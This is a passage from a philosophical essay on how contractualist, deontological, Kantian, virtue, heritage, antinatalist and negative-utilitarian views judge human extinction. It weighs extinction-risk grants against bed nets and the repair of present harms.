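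Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in contractualism itself rules out claims by people who might never exist. They rely on a late paper in which Parfit argued that coming into existence can be good for a person even if it isn't better for her than never existing. A possible person might then have an "existential" claim on us. They add that critics wrongly assume that such a claim must be equivalent to an existing person's claim to a benefit.

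A weaker claim would be easier to accept, since few people think that a couple who decide against having a child have gravely wronged someone. But it would be outweighed by most claims of living people. Because contractualists compare claims one at a time, 10^20 weak claims would not combine into a strong one. Beard and Kaczmarek may have shown that a contractualist can object to extinction on behalf of future people, but she still couldn't appeal to their number, which is what makes extinction so bad on the total view.

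Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to each other, and he allowed that other things have value. So a contractualist can consistently regret the end of civilisation and think it a reason to act. But if Finneron-Burns is right, a contractualist can't say that letting civilisation end wrongs anybody merely because civilisation is lost.

### People whose existence depends on the choice

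Duties to future people face a further difficulty even if humanity survives. Suppose a government chooses cheap energy over protecting the climate, and Mina is born in 2200 into a hot, impoverished country. Her life is hard but worth living. She seems to have a complaint against the government, yet its policy hasn't made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The policy affected where people worked, whom they met and when they conceived, so if the government had protected the climate, other people would have been born and Mina would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous, and it applies to nearly everyone who will be born in the distant future.

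A consequentialist can reply that the cooler world is better because its people have better lives, whoever they are. But if duties are owed to particular people, it is unclear whom the government owed the cooler world to.

The problem also affects Greaves's idea of raising average well-being in the far future without changing how many people live. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Mogensen presents this idea as a way to avoid disputes about population, but the better-off people would usually be different people from those who would otherwise have lived. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that this leaves room for a view on which improving the far future is the best thing we can do, by an astronomical margin, but we are not required to do it.

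Some deontologists think that people who do not yet exist can have rights against us. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, imagines a generation that neglects the climate for trivial benefits, although it knows what this will do to people two thousand years later. A century on, another generation repairs the damage, so the distant people suffer no harm. Floris thinks the first generation still wronged them, because it did not consider their claims when it decided. He compares this with our duties to the dead, whose wishes we can respect or ignore even though they no longer exist. He calls distant future people "expected persons", meaning persons with a sufficient probability of existing, and holds that they already have rights against us.

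Floris's account of future people is one of the more generous deontological ones, but he also argues that their rights are weaker than those of people alive today, because being a person is a more valuable property than being an expected person. He concludes that respecting future people's rights should be a key moral priority, but that deontologists cannot accept the stronger claim that our effect on the far future is the most important feature of what we do now.

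His account supports a duty to leave a decent world more clearly than a duty to ensure that anyone lives in it. No particular person has much chance of existing in the year 4026, so the rights presumably belong to whoever is alive then. Those rights can forbid us to leave these people a ruined climate, but it is hard to see how they could require us to ensure that such people exist, because if humanity dies out, there will be nobody to hold them.

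### One large claim against billions of small ones

Everyone now alive has a strong interest in not dying in a catastrophe, and no contractualist denies that this interest counts. But a grant to prevent extinction usually makes only a tiny difference to each person's chance of survival. *If contractualism, then AMF*, a paper from the research organisation Rethink Priorities by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator, argues in three steps that contractualists should therefore give instead to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that distributes bed nets.

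The argument starts from Jones's case, which suggests that preventing a few grave harms comes before preventing any number of comparatively tiny ones. It then extends this to risks of harm. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. You can remove either Amy's risk or theirs. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation, and helping Amy would save half a life. But Amy stands to gain fifty times as much as any of the others, so her claim is probably stronger. On this argument, providing bed nets is like helping Amy and preventing extinction is like helping the 200, because a net improves a child's prospects much more than most work on extinction risk improves anyone's.

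The move from harms to risks depends on ex ante contractualism, which measures the strength of a person's claim by how much her prospects improve, judged before anyone knows what will happen. Rethink Priorities considers this the most plausible version of contractualism. This version explains, for instance, why a mass vaccination programme can be justifiable to everyone who takes part even though the vaccine will almost certainly harm a few of them.

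People who don't yet exist have almost no claim, because the chance that any particular one of them will exist is minute. This is true even if we know who the parents will be, since a man produces about 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has some 350,000 eggs. For living people, the result depends on how much a project reduces the risk. Rethink Priorities treats one in 10,000 as a commonly assumed reduction. It also cites Ord's estimates of the risks themselves, which are one in a million for an asteroid that causes extinction and one in 30 for the largest human-made risk other than AI.

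A rough example shows how the theory differs from counting expected lives. If £20 buys four nets that protect eight children, £41 million protects 16.4 million children. At £5,000 per life saved, that saves 8,200 of them and lowers each child's risk of death by an average of 1 in 2,000. Suppose the same sum could instead cut the risk of extinction within our lifetimes by one in a million, or pay for one dying patient's treatment.

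| Use of £41 million | Lives saved in expectation | Gain in each person's chance of survival | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 8,200 | 1 in 2,000 | Thousands of children survive |
| Cutting extinction risk | 8,200 | 1 in 1,000,000 | No difference |
| Treating one patient | 1 | Almost 1 | One person survives |

On ex ante contractualism, each child's claim is 500 times as strong as anyone's claim to the cut in extinction risk, so the nets come first even though both options save the same number of lives in expectation. But the patient's claim is about 2,000 times as strong as the child's, so by the same reasoning one patient comes before thousands of children. This is a problem for Rethink Priorities because few people will accept that conclusion, and it gives contractualists good reason to consider another way of treating risk.

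They can do so by looking at complaints ex post, so that the relevant complaints belong to whoever would actually suffer the harm, even if nobody can yet tell who that is. Suppose exactly one person in a group of a million will die of a disease unless everyone in the group takes a pill that causes nausea. Each person's own risk is so small that she may reasonably prefer to skip the pill, so ex ante everyone has a complaint against the treatment. But ex post, one death outweighs a million cases of nausea.

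This approach gives a better result for nets, but it doesn't strengthen the case for preventing extinction much. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) collects work by supporters and critics of the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Emma Curran's chapter, "Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People", compares the two approaches. Curran grants that future people have the same kinds of complaint as present people and holds the size of the population fixed, so her argument doesn't rely on the non-identity problem.

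In her main case, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease, and a cheap pill would protect them all. Arthur already has the disease, and an expensive treatment will almost certainly cure him. We can't afford both. The pill saves 5,000 lives in expectation. If the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without it, and an ex post contractualist can side with them against Arthur. But if the risks are linked, so that either all 100 million people die or none do, each person's complaint about dying is discounted by 99.995%, and Arthur's complaint is far stronger than any of them.

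Extinction is the most extreme linked risk, whereas malaria kills children more or less independently. Ex post contractualists can therefore rank bed nets above treating the patient, and treating the patient above cutting extinction risk by one in a million. The case for nets looks better on the ex post approach than on the one Rethink Priorities adopts, but preventing extinction comes last on both.

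One might take this as evidence against contractualism. Curran describes a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a nearby city. The authorities can either pay for engineering work to protect the city or treat Donald, a dying patient elsewhere. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and surely a government may do it. But the risk is linked, meaning that the volcano will kill either everyone in the city or no one, so contractualism seems to require saving Donald.

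Curran accepts that this would be hard to defend and suggests two ways to avoid it. A government that runs many such projects can be nearly certain that some will save lives, so it can justify the whole programme even if it couldn't justify each project alone. She objects that a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives still has only discounted complaints in its favour, and that useless projects could be justified by attaching them to a successful programme. She also suggests that the chance of saving lives is low only because eruptions are rare. Evacuation plans and earthquake-proof buildings work, and over a long enough period they will probably be needed. She argues that the chance is low for far-future catastrophes because we can't reliably control what happens, and waiting longer doesn't help.

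Preventing extinction in the near future falls somewhere between these cases. A country can suffer many floods, but humanity can go extinct only once, so a programme can't rely on saving some worlds and losing others. But if the risk this century is substantial and we know how to reduce it, the complaints in favour of acting need only a modest discount. Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI risk beats malaria nets even on contractualism if the probability of extinction in the lifetimes of living people is high enough and a donor can reduce it enough. Fischer and his collaborator doubt that most people hold estimates that high.

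With the figures in the table, the donor would need to cut the risk by 1 in 2,000 to benefit each living person as much as a net benefits a child. If returns stayed constant, that would cost about £20 billion. A cut of 1 in 10,000 would benefit each person a fifth as much, and contractualists may disagree about that case. Many of them take the number of people into account when individual claims are close in strength, so they hold that one should remove a 49% risk of death from 1,000 people before removing a 50% risk from one person. If a fifth is close enough, the claims of 8.2 billion people would take priority. Contractualists don't agree on how close the claims must be, and this question matters at least as much as their views on future generations.

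The case for nets doesn't automatically carry over to present AI harms either. An identifiable victim of fraud or a sexual deepfake has a stronger claim to help if it will almost certainly benefit her than if it has only a remote chance of providing the same benefit, but she may have less to lose than a child at risk of malaria. A duty of redress doesn't always take priority either. Rethink Priorities imagines that Bill has maliciously smashed Ann's window and can either repair it or save Carl, a stranger, from an agonising death, in which case he should save Carl.

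### Whether rational nature must continue

Kantians may seem to have a more direct argument against extinction. Kant held that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant rational nature, the capacity to set ends and act for reasons. If nothing else can equal this capacity in value, its disappearance might seem the worst thing that could happen. Kant also objects to suicide because a person who kills herself removes morality from the world as far as she can. Someone who killed all human beings would remove it completely, if there are no other rational beings.

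The value of rational nature is an argument against destroying rational beings, but it doesn't follow that we must produce more of them. Kant says that rational nature is an end we must never act against, and contrasts it with ends that we bring about. If its value obliged us to keep it in existence, it would presumably also oblige us to create as many rational beings as we could, which hardly any Kantian believes. Kant also thought that a person's dignity is beyond price and has no equivalent for which it could be exchanged, so we can't calculate the value of the future by multiplying one person's dignity by 10^20.

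Another Kantian argument starts from the test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. If everyone chose to remain childless, humanity would die out, so choosing childlessness may be wrong. But the same reasoning would make it wrong to become a dentist, since humanity would starve if everyone did. A childless person can instead act on a principle that everyone could follow, which is to have no children as long as enough other people want them. Even if too few people wanted children, treating people as ends would rule out forcing them to become parents. At most, the argument seems to support a duty not to take away other people's chance to continue the species.

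Philip Pettit's distinction between honouring and promoting a value explains why Kantian arguments tend to stop short of a duty to ensure that humanity continues. Honouring a value means acting in accordance with it oneself, while promoting it means increasing the amount of it in the world. Someone who honours honesty won't lie even to prevent five other lies, but someone who wants to promote it might. A person can honour rational nature perfectly by respecting everyone she deals with, even if she belongs to the last generation of humanity. She has a duty to ensure that rational nature continues only if she must also promote it.

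A third position is that we have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist. Mogensen mentions G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, who apply this to humanity. Their view supports continuing the species without assuming that possible people have claims or adding up future lives. But it also narrows the range of futures worth protecting, since, as Mogensen notes, someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is may see little point in preserving descendants who have become radically alien. It is also unclear how strong the reason to conserve humanity is. Most people think we should preserve great paintings and ancient forests, but they also think saving a child's life matters more.

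### How far a duty to do good reaches

Pummer argues in *Moral Agreement on Saving the World* that any minimally plausible deontological theory includes a duty to promote the good. Including this duty does not make a theory consequentialist. W. D. Ross, who was not a consequentialist, listed beneficence among several basic duties, next to keeping promises and repairing wrongs. Kant also recognised a duty to help others, with considerable freedom in how and when to do it. Pummer is right that a deontologist who saw no reason to save humanity would be hard to take seriously.

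Whether a reason to prevent extinction takes priority depends on how the duty to promote the good compares with other duties. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), suppose that when enough is at stake, constraints and prerogatives tend to become insignificant, so that one ought to do what is best. Mogensen calls this the Stakes Principle. He accepts that it is natural to imagine duties on a pair of scales, where enough weight on one side always tips the balance, but he thinks the case of Jones is a counterexample. If each viewer's enjoyment is worth something, we can make the total as large as we like by adding viewers, and we should still rescue Jones.

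A defender of the principle could answer that rescuing Jones has the better outcome, however many people are watching. Mogensen replies with a chain of comparisons. It would be better to spare a large crowd slightly milder shocks than to spare Jones, and better still to spare an even larger crowd something slightly milder. The chain continues in this way until it reaches an enormous crowd who would otherwise miss a few minutes of football. If each outcome in the chain is better than the one before, the last is better than the first, so leaving Jones to suffer has the better outcome.

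Mogensen denies that the same chain shows we ought to leave him there, because we can be obliged to choose A over B and B over C without being obliged to choose A over C. In an example he takes from Frick and Frances Kamm, a train is heading for five people. You could divert it onto a track where it would kill one person, or you could push that same person in front of it, which would stop the train but leave her with a life barely worth living. You ought to divert the train rather than let it kill the five, and you ought to let it kill the five rather than push her. But it isn't true that you ought to divert the train rather than push her, since pushing her is better for her and worse for nobody.

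The objection has force, but the losses to everyone else in Jones's case are trivial, unlike deaths. Deontologists who would save five lives rather than one can also think that the deaths of eight billion people matter more than the deaths of a thousand. For them, the dispute is again about risk. As Mogensen reports, Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that efforts to improve the far future usually give each of an enormous number of possible people a very small chance of a significant benefit. Someone who regards such a chance as a trivial benefit will give priority to people she can almost certainly help, just as she gives Jones priority over the viewers.

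Prerogatives allow the grant-maker to keep some of her money, but once she has decided to give away all 100 units, they matter less than her other duties, because neither E nor P serves her own interests. Suppose her foundation made its fortune from software that fraudsters used, and she owes their victims 30 units. If that debt takes precedence, the duty to promote the good applies only to the remaining 70. She may well give all 70 to preventing extinction if she adds up expected lives and includes future people, but she may give it none if she compares individual claims one at a time.

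## What virtue and heritage views say about extinction

Toby Ord appealed to humanity's character and its debts to the past partly to persuade people who are unmoved by the number of future lives. Someone can think it reckless to gamble with the human species, or ungrateful to let it end, without any view about what 10^20 possible people are worth. But people can be reckless or ungrateful in many other ways, so a grant-maker who wants to avoid both faults has to consider more than extinction.

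### Whether humanity has a character

Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is gaining great power but is still unwise. We would worry about a teenager who risked the rest of her life for one evening's fun, and a species that risks its future for a few decades of faster growth seems to have the same fault. Ord therefore suggests treating humanity as a single agent made up of everyone who ever lives, and asking which of its dispositions help or harm its chances of flourishing. He calls the helpful ones civilizational virtues. They include prudence and patience, as well as compassion and care toward animals and the environment.

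Ord leaves open whether these virtues matter morally in themselves or are just useful for diagnosing what is going wrong. If they are only useful for diagnosis, they give us no new reason to prevent extinction. Calling humanity imprudent then means it is endangering its own flourishing, and some other theory has to explain why that flourishing matters.

If the virtues do matter in themselves, humanity must be capable of having them. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, argues that it is. A group can have qualities that its members lack, as when a scientific community corrects errors that its individual researchers are too biased to notice. On a loose account, a group is virtuous if it reliably behaves well. On a stricter one, which Sandberg takes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, the members must commit themselves to a good end because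 it is good, and reliably achieve it. A market that makes a country prosperous while every trader pursues his own interest meets only the loose standard.

Sandberg thinks humanity sometimes comes close to the strict standard, as when scientists notice an environmental danger, campaigners publicise it and governments agree on a treaty, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987. But he concedes that a world of rival states may not have enough control over its collective actions to be a fully autonomous agent. If so, a war that nobody wanted could end in extinction without showing any vice in humanity as a whole, because humanity would not have chosen anything collectively.

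Many virtues also change or disappear at this scale. Temperance is moderation in pleasure, and a civilization presumably feels none. A person's patience is relative to her own lifespan, whereas a patient civilization might leave coal in the ground for people born centuries later, leaving everyone now alive somewhat worse off. Prudence is easier to apply to a civilization, but it has limits. A civilization that gives up everything else to become very slightly safer isn't admirably prudent, just as a person who never leaves the house because of the traffic isn't. Sandberg pairs caution with courage, and he allows that a civilization that knows it will end one day can choose which risks to accept.

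### What a virtuous person would do

Even if humanity is culpably imprudent, the grant-maker herself may not be. Virtue ethicists would look at her own motives and choices, and Sandberg lists several individual virtues that could lead her to protect the future: gratitude to past generations, compassion and fairness towards later ones, and solidarity with the rest of humanity. He also discusses the writer Jonathan Schell, who opposed nuclear weapons out of a love like that of parents for their children, extended to future generations and all life. A grant-maker who felt none of this, and found the end of humanity uninteresting, would have a flaw in her character.

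The same virtues also give her reason to care about people alive now. Compassion moves her to care about a woman whose face someone has put into a sexual deepfake, and justice requires people to compensate those they have cheated. Virtue ethicists usually rely on practical wisdom to settle such conflicts, rather than a formula. Practical wisdom is the ability to see which considerations matter most in a particular case, and two wise people might divide the 100 units differently.

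Numbers affect what a virtuous person does, since it would be callous to let a thousand people die to spare one person some embarrassment. But hardly anyone thinks that good people's concern grows in strict proportion to the number affected, so virtue ethics doesn't directly imply that the stakes of extinction are as enormous as they are on the total view. Under virtue ethics, the fault also lies more in how people face the danger than in the outcome. If an asteroid that nobody could have foreseen killed everyone tomorrow, that would be terrible, but it would reveal no failure of character.

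### Debts to the dead

The politician Edmund Burke, whom EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* quotes, described society as a partnership that includes the dead and the unborn as well as the living. As an argument against extinction, the idea has four steps:

1. Science, art and good institutions take many generations to build.
2. Each generation receives what earlier ones built and can add to it.
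3. Whoever accepts such an inheritance owes it to the earlier partners to look after it and pass it on.
4. If humanity dies out, there is nobody to pass it on to, so a generation that lets this happen fails all the earlier ones.

The third step needs a defence, because nobody now alive agreed to join the partnership. The duty also covers much more than extinction. Burke was attacking the French revolutionaries, who meant to survive but wanted to discard institutions that he thought they held in trust. A generation that forgot its laws, languages and literature would fail the dead even if its population doubled. On this view, the number of future people hardly matters, provided there are enough to take care of the inheritance.

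In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard give a more precise account of what we owe the dead. They think the dead would have a complaint if everyone freely decided not to have children, whereas on views like Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's, nobody would. They support this with the case of Jeff, who needs a liver transplant. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting what Michael gave up for him.

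One argument against extinction holds that if someone makes a great sacrifice beyond her duty, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs her by failing to promote that good. Many people in the past gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity. On this view, extinction would wrong them by making their sacrifices less worthwhile, even if every living person consented to it.

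Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what is involved in realising the benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that people who waste a sacrifice betray anyone's trust. If she gave her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they would start a college fund for their children, and they spent it on a new kitchen, she thinks they would not have betrayed her trust, because they had not agreed to anything.

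Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray her trust, but may be justified in doing so. This makes the duty more plausible but weaker. They say its strength depends on how much more worthwhile fulfilling it would make the earlier sacrifice, how much the living would have to give up, and how well the duty fits the burdens people are disposed to bear anyway. Nobody can oblige another person to accept a greater sacrifice than she made herself.

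Finneron-Burns also thinks they rely, without support, on Parfit's idea that coming into existence can be good for a person. They reply that they need only this idea, not a duty to create anyone. Without the idea, they say, it is hard to explain why people born since the Cold War should be grateful to Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed military orders during a false alarm and so helped avert a nuclear war. Many of these people would never have existed if that war had happened.

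On this account, a larger good future makes past sacrifices more worthwhile, so the number of future people matters, but only up to a point, because there is a limit to what any living person can owe the dead. The purpose of the sacrifices also matters. For example, some people went to prison for the right to form a union. If workers who label data for AI companies now face conditions that those campaigners fought to abolish, improving those conditions also makes the campaigners' sacrifices more worthwhile.

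### Projects that successors could finish

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, doubts that debts to the dead explain why extinction would be bad. He thinks extinction would be bad if it happened soon because it would cut short projects worth finishing. Our species is about 300,000 years old but began farming only 12,000 years ago, and most of its scientific discoveries are far more recent.

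Knutzen distinguishes the value of perpetuating something from the value of making progress with it. Artists could go on making art forever, but art has no clear goal that would complete it. The goal of science is the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can bring it closer. He compares this progress to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they never see. Finishing a project is valuable only if its goal is valuable, so we have no reason to continue something merely because we have started it.

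Knutzen describes this value as a kind of meaning, separate from welfare. Suppose humanity could either last a long time with little cultural progress, or last a shorter time and reach its full cultural potential. Average welfare is the same in both futures, so the longer one contains more welfare in total. Knutzen thinks the shorter one would be more meaningful, and that this can be a reason to choose it. On this view, extinction isn't worse when more people are lost, except to the extent that they would have gotten more science done. A permanent collapse into subsistence farming would be about as bad as extinction.

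Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, argues that if a shared history is meaningful in the way a single life is, our reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from those Knutzen gives. Masny also notes that Knutzen's account doesn't imply that extinction would be bad at every point in history. If people had never taken up science, or had already completed it, its unfinished state could not be a reason to go on.

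### What present lives depend on

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death. He expects that few of us would be indifferent to the news just because we would already be dead, and infers that we value things besides our own experiences. He thinks we would be dismayed immediately, because valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, and doubts that we would weigh the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and injustice.

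Scheffler then asks which activities would still seem worth doing. Cancer research might not, because a cure may be decades away and even an immediate one would help people only briefly. Much political activism and institutional reform would seem pointless for similar reasons. He concludes that other people's survival matters to us in its own right, and also because many other things matter to us only if we can count on others surviving. Some of our dismay would be about the violent deaths of people we love, but course notes from Pomona College describe another scenario from his lectures, in which there are no such deaths and people just stop having children.

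This argument explains why someone who doesn't care about population totals could still dread extinction. The dread depends on whether people live after us, not on how many, and a few more centuries would be enough for most of the projects Scheffler mentions. In *A good exit*, Handfield similarly thinks that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations.

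The argument is less helpful to someone choosing between grants. A cancer researcher who knew that humanity was doomed might give up, but she wouldn't work any differently if a grant reduced the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9999%. Some work on present harms would also still be worthwhile if Scheffler's asteroid were coming, since a woman who had lost her savings to an AI-assisted fraud would still want them back.

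Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, holds that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for anyone. He has in mind our capacity for language and rational thought, our responsiveness to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history. The right response to something with final value is to cherish and protect it, which doesn't require wanting more of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx wants it to last but doesn't want a second one. Frick thinks we likewise have reason to keep humanity going but no reason to make it more numerous.

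Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, replies that humanity is more like a forest than the Sphinx. Trees die, so preserving a forest means planting new ones. Preserving humanity likewise requires new people, but only enough to replace those who die, so the badness of extinction still doesn't grow with the size of the population. Frick also cares about more than survival. He imagines a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species continues, but much of what made it valuable is gone, because it has no memory, traditions or parents who know their children.

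Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that if humanity has any value beyond the welfare of its members, that value would justify continuing some histories that contain more misery than happiness. Total welfare would be zero in a future where half of all lives are barely worth living and half are barely not worth living. If only welfare mattered, this future would be exactly as good as extinction. If humanity is also valuable in itself, the future is better than extinction, and it would remain better even if slightly more of the lives were bad. Defenders could reply that humanity is valuable in itself only when most lives are good, but Fanciullo considers such restrictions arbitrary.

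Some people will accept that result if the misery is slight. Accepting it no matter how great the misery would be much harder. Frick himself says that the reason to preserve humanity would presumably be outweighed or cancelled if future lives were not worth living. So final value, as he understands it, doesn't have lexical priority over welfare.

### Survivors and successors

People who want to preserve humanity may want to preserve different things. In one of Finneron-Burns's cases, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. Neither case is extinction yet, but science would end and almost nothing of humanity's inheritance would remain. Under most of these arguments, the survivors would have to be numerous and capable enough to carry on the culture.

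The answer is less clear if AI systems carried on the culture without us. The table below gives the answer each argument most naturally supports.

| Argument | What is bad | Worse if more future people are lost? | Would AI successors be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's civilizational virtues | Careless or short-sighted conduct | Somewhat | Perhaps, if humanity chose this wisely |
| Burke's partnership | Failing to pass on the inheritance | Hardly | Only if they count as heirs |
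| Kaczmarek and Beard's debts | Wasting past sacrifices | Yes, within limits | Depends on what people made the sacrifices for |
| Knutzen's projects | Stopping before worthwhile goals are reached | No | Probably, in the case of science |
| Scheffler's attachments | Losing the people and practices we care about | No | Mostly not |
| Frick's final value | Losing something valuable in itself | No | Depends on whether its value lies in the species or its capacities |

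Ord and Nick Bostrom define "humanity" broadly enough to include successors of the right kind, but Finneron-Burns defines it as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Her reason is that it matters to us that members of our own species are the ones doing these things. Her view fits Scheffler's argument well. Someone who values only scientific and artistic achievement could object to how AI systems came to replace us, but not to the absence of people afterwards.

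### Whether survival comes first because everything needs it

Heirs often take on debts along with assets. A society that owes its wealth partly to slavery or stolen land has inherited an obligation to make amends, and the grant-maker's foundation may owe money to victims of fraud. Ord has suggested that past wrongs are also a reason for humanity to survive, since only survivors can put them right. Knutzen disagrees because he thinks injustice gives us reason to make sure the human story is just if it continues, but no reason to continue it. On either view, the victims have a claim now, and many will die long before humanity is safe from extinction. A person could therefore condemn extinction as a betrayal of the past and still put making amends ahead of preventing extinction.

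Nobody can pay debts, finish science or show any virtue after humanity has died out. Sandberg likewise says that all the other civilizational virtues depend on continued existence. If survival is a precondition of everything else, it may seem that preventing extinction must come first on every view that values anything people do.

But a grant to E only slightly raises the chance of survival, and this gain has to be weighed against what the money could do elsewhere. Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives and *V* the value of what people do if it does, according to the grant-maker's virtue or heritage view. If nothing of value remains after extinction, she should maximize *p* × *V*. Suppose that *p* starts at 0.9 and *V* at 100, and that the first units spent on each aim do the most good. These figures are invented and far too large for a real grant.

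| Units to E | Units to P | *p* | *V* | *p* × *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.912 | 100 | 91.2 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.910 | 101 | 91.9 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.900 | 101.2 | 91.1 |

She does best by dividing the money, although survival is necessary for everything she values. After the first 40 units, further spending on E raises *p* too little to justify neglecting P. If survival were much less likely, or much cheaper to secure, she should spend more on it. The product is also zero if *V* is zero, so the same reasoning would show that making life worth continuing comes first, and the two can't both come first. Similarly, people need food, clean water and peace to get anything done, but governments don't spend their whole budgets on any one of these.

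The example assumes that present repair makes up a noticeable part of what matters. Virtue ethicists and followers of Burke can easily accept this, but it is harder to accept if only unfinished projects count, because much of science's potential progress is still to come and compensating fraud victims does little to advance it. A grant-maker who cared only about unfinished projects would have good reason to give most of her money to E, as long as it made a real difference to humanity's chances. But Knutzen doesn't claim that only these projects count. He says that ensuring everyone has enough to eat may be more important than sending another probe into space, even though only the probe might be a reason to keep the human story going.

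## Views that do not condemn extinction, and the reply from keeping options open

A few philosophers deny that the end of humanity would be a loss, and some think it would be an improvement. Pummer left out views on which suffering matters far more than happiness when he claimed that all minimally plausible theories agree. Someone who is unsure about ethics can't leave them out so easily, because she may give them some credence. To see what they imply, she has to ask separately whether it would be good if there were no more people and whether anyone may kill the people there are.

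### Benatar's asymmetry

The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument, which Mogensen examines, compares a person's life with the alternative in which she never exists:

1. If she exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good.
2. If she never exists, the absence of that pain is good, although nobody is there to enjoy it.
3. If she never exists, the absence of that pleasure is not bad, because nobody is there to miss it.
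4. Existing therefore has a disadvantage over never existing, namely the pain, but no advantage.
5. It is therefore worse for her to exist, however much pleasure she has.

Every life contains some pain, so Benatar concludes that it would be better if there were no more people, and no conscious life at all. Step 3 has some intuitive support, since hardly anyone mourns the happy people who might have lived on Mars, but we would pity anyone suffering there.

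Mogensen objects to the move from step 4 to step 5. Suppose Csaba could have a life with a mild pleasure worth 1 in each half and no suffering. Benatar says that such a life is neither a benefit nor a harm, so it is no worse for Csaba than never existing. Now suppose the first half is worth 5 and the second −1. Most people would think this life better for him than the mild one, because the extra pleasure more than makes up for the pain. If they are right, it can't be worse than never existing, since the mild life isn't. But Benatar's conclusion requires it to be worse. If he accepts that it is both better than the mild life and worse than never existing, his rankings are circular. Otherwise he has to deny that it is ever worth suffering a little at one time for greater happiness at another.

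Benatar also argues, less abstractly, that most human lives go much worse than people think. In an international survey that Mogensen cites, about 84% of respondents called themselves very or quite happy. Benatar thinks such answers are unreliable because people are biased towards a rosy view of their own lives. That bias may well exist, but for his argument to work, it would have to be so strong that most people who call themselves happy have lives that were not worth starting.

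Neither argument supports killing anyone. Benatar thinks that a life that was not worth starting may still be worth continuing, and that death usually harms the person who dies. He favours extinction through people no longer having children. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, estimates that this would take 110 to 120 years, the longest that anyone now alive could live. A grant-maker who agreed with Benatar would not want humanity to last but would still have a strong reason to stop an AI system from killing eight billion people.

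### Negative utilitarianism and the destruction of the world

Negative utilitarians think we should minimize total suffering, and they give no weight to happiness. In 1958, R. N. Smart imagined someone with a weapon that could kill every human being instantly and painlessly. On this theory, it would be right to use the weapon, because anyone who lives on will suffer something, if only toothache. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own form of consequentialism.

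Mogensen points out a gap in Smart's version of the objection. Killing all humans would end human suffering but might not minimise total suffering, since animals suffer too. Negative utilitarianism clearly favours painlessly destroying all beings that can suffer, but it favours human extinction alone only if that would reduce total suffering.

Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarians, who subtract suffering from happiness, have a very similar problem. Suppose someone has these options, with invented amounts of happiness and suffering:

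| | Happiness | Suffering | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Kill everyone and replace them with new beings | 150 | 70 | 80 |
| Kill everyone and replace nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A traditional utilitarian should kill and replace everyone, because that gives the highest balance of well-being over suffering, while a negative utilitarian should kill everyone and replace nobody. If the only choice is between leaving people alone and killing and replacing them, the negative utilitarian should leave them alone, but the traditional utilitarian should still kill and replace them.

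Utilitarians of both kinds can reply that killing everyone would rarely have the best results in practice, or that people do better in the long run if they follow a firm rule against killing. Knutsson adds that killing seems easier to justify when it prevents suffering, as in putting down an injured animal, than when it makes room for happier beings. But putting down the animal spares it pain, whereas Smart's weapon would kill many people who are glad to be alive, partly to prevent the suffering of others. Knutsson's argument works better as a comparison, because it shows that traditional utilitarians can't easily cite world destruction as a reason to prefer their own theory. Someone who thinks that no improvement in total happiness or suffering could justify killing everyone can still reject both theories.

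Johan Gustafsson accepts that many familiar objections apply to both traditional and negative utilitarianism, but he has proposed new ones that he thinks affect only negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that traditional utilitarianism faces analogous cases, and worse ones. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises negative utilitarianism with a needs-based theory of value to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

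Someone who accepts the negative utilitarian's ranking of outcomes might think an empty world better than ours and still hold that nobody may kill to bring it about. She would see no loss in extinction itself. But a violent extinction would involve a great deal of suffering, and whatever came after it might too.

### Whether the timing matters

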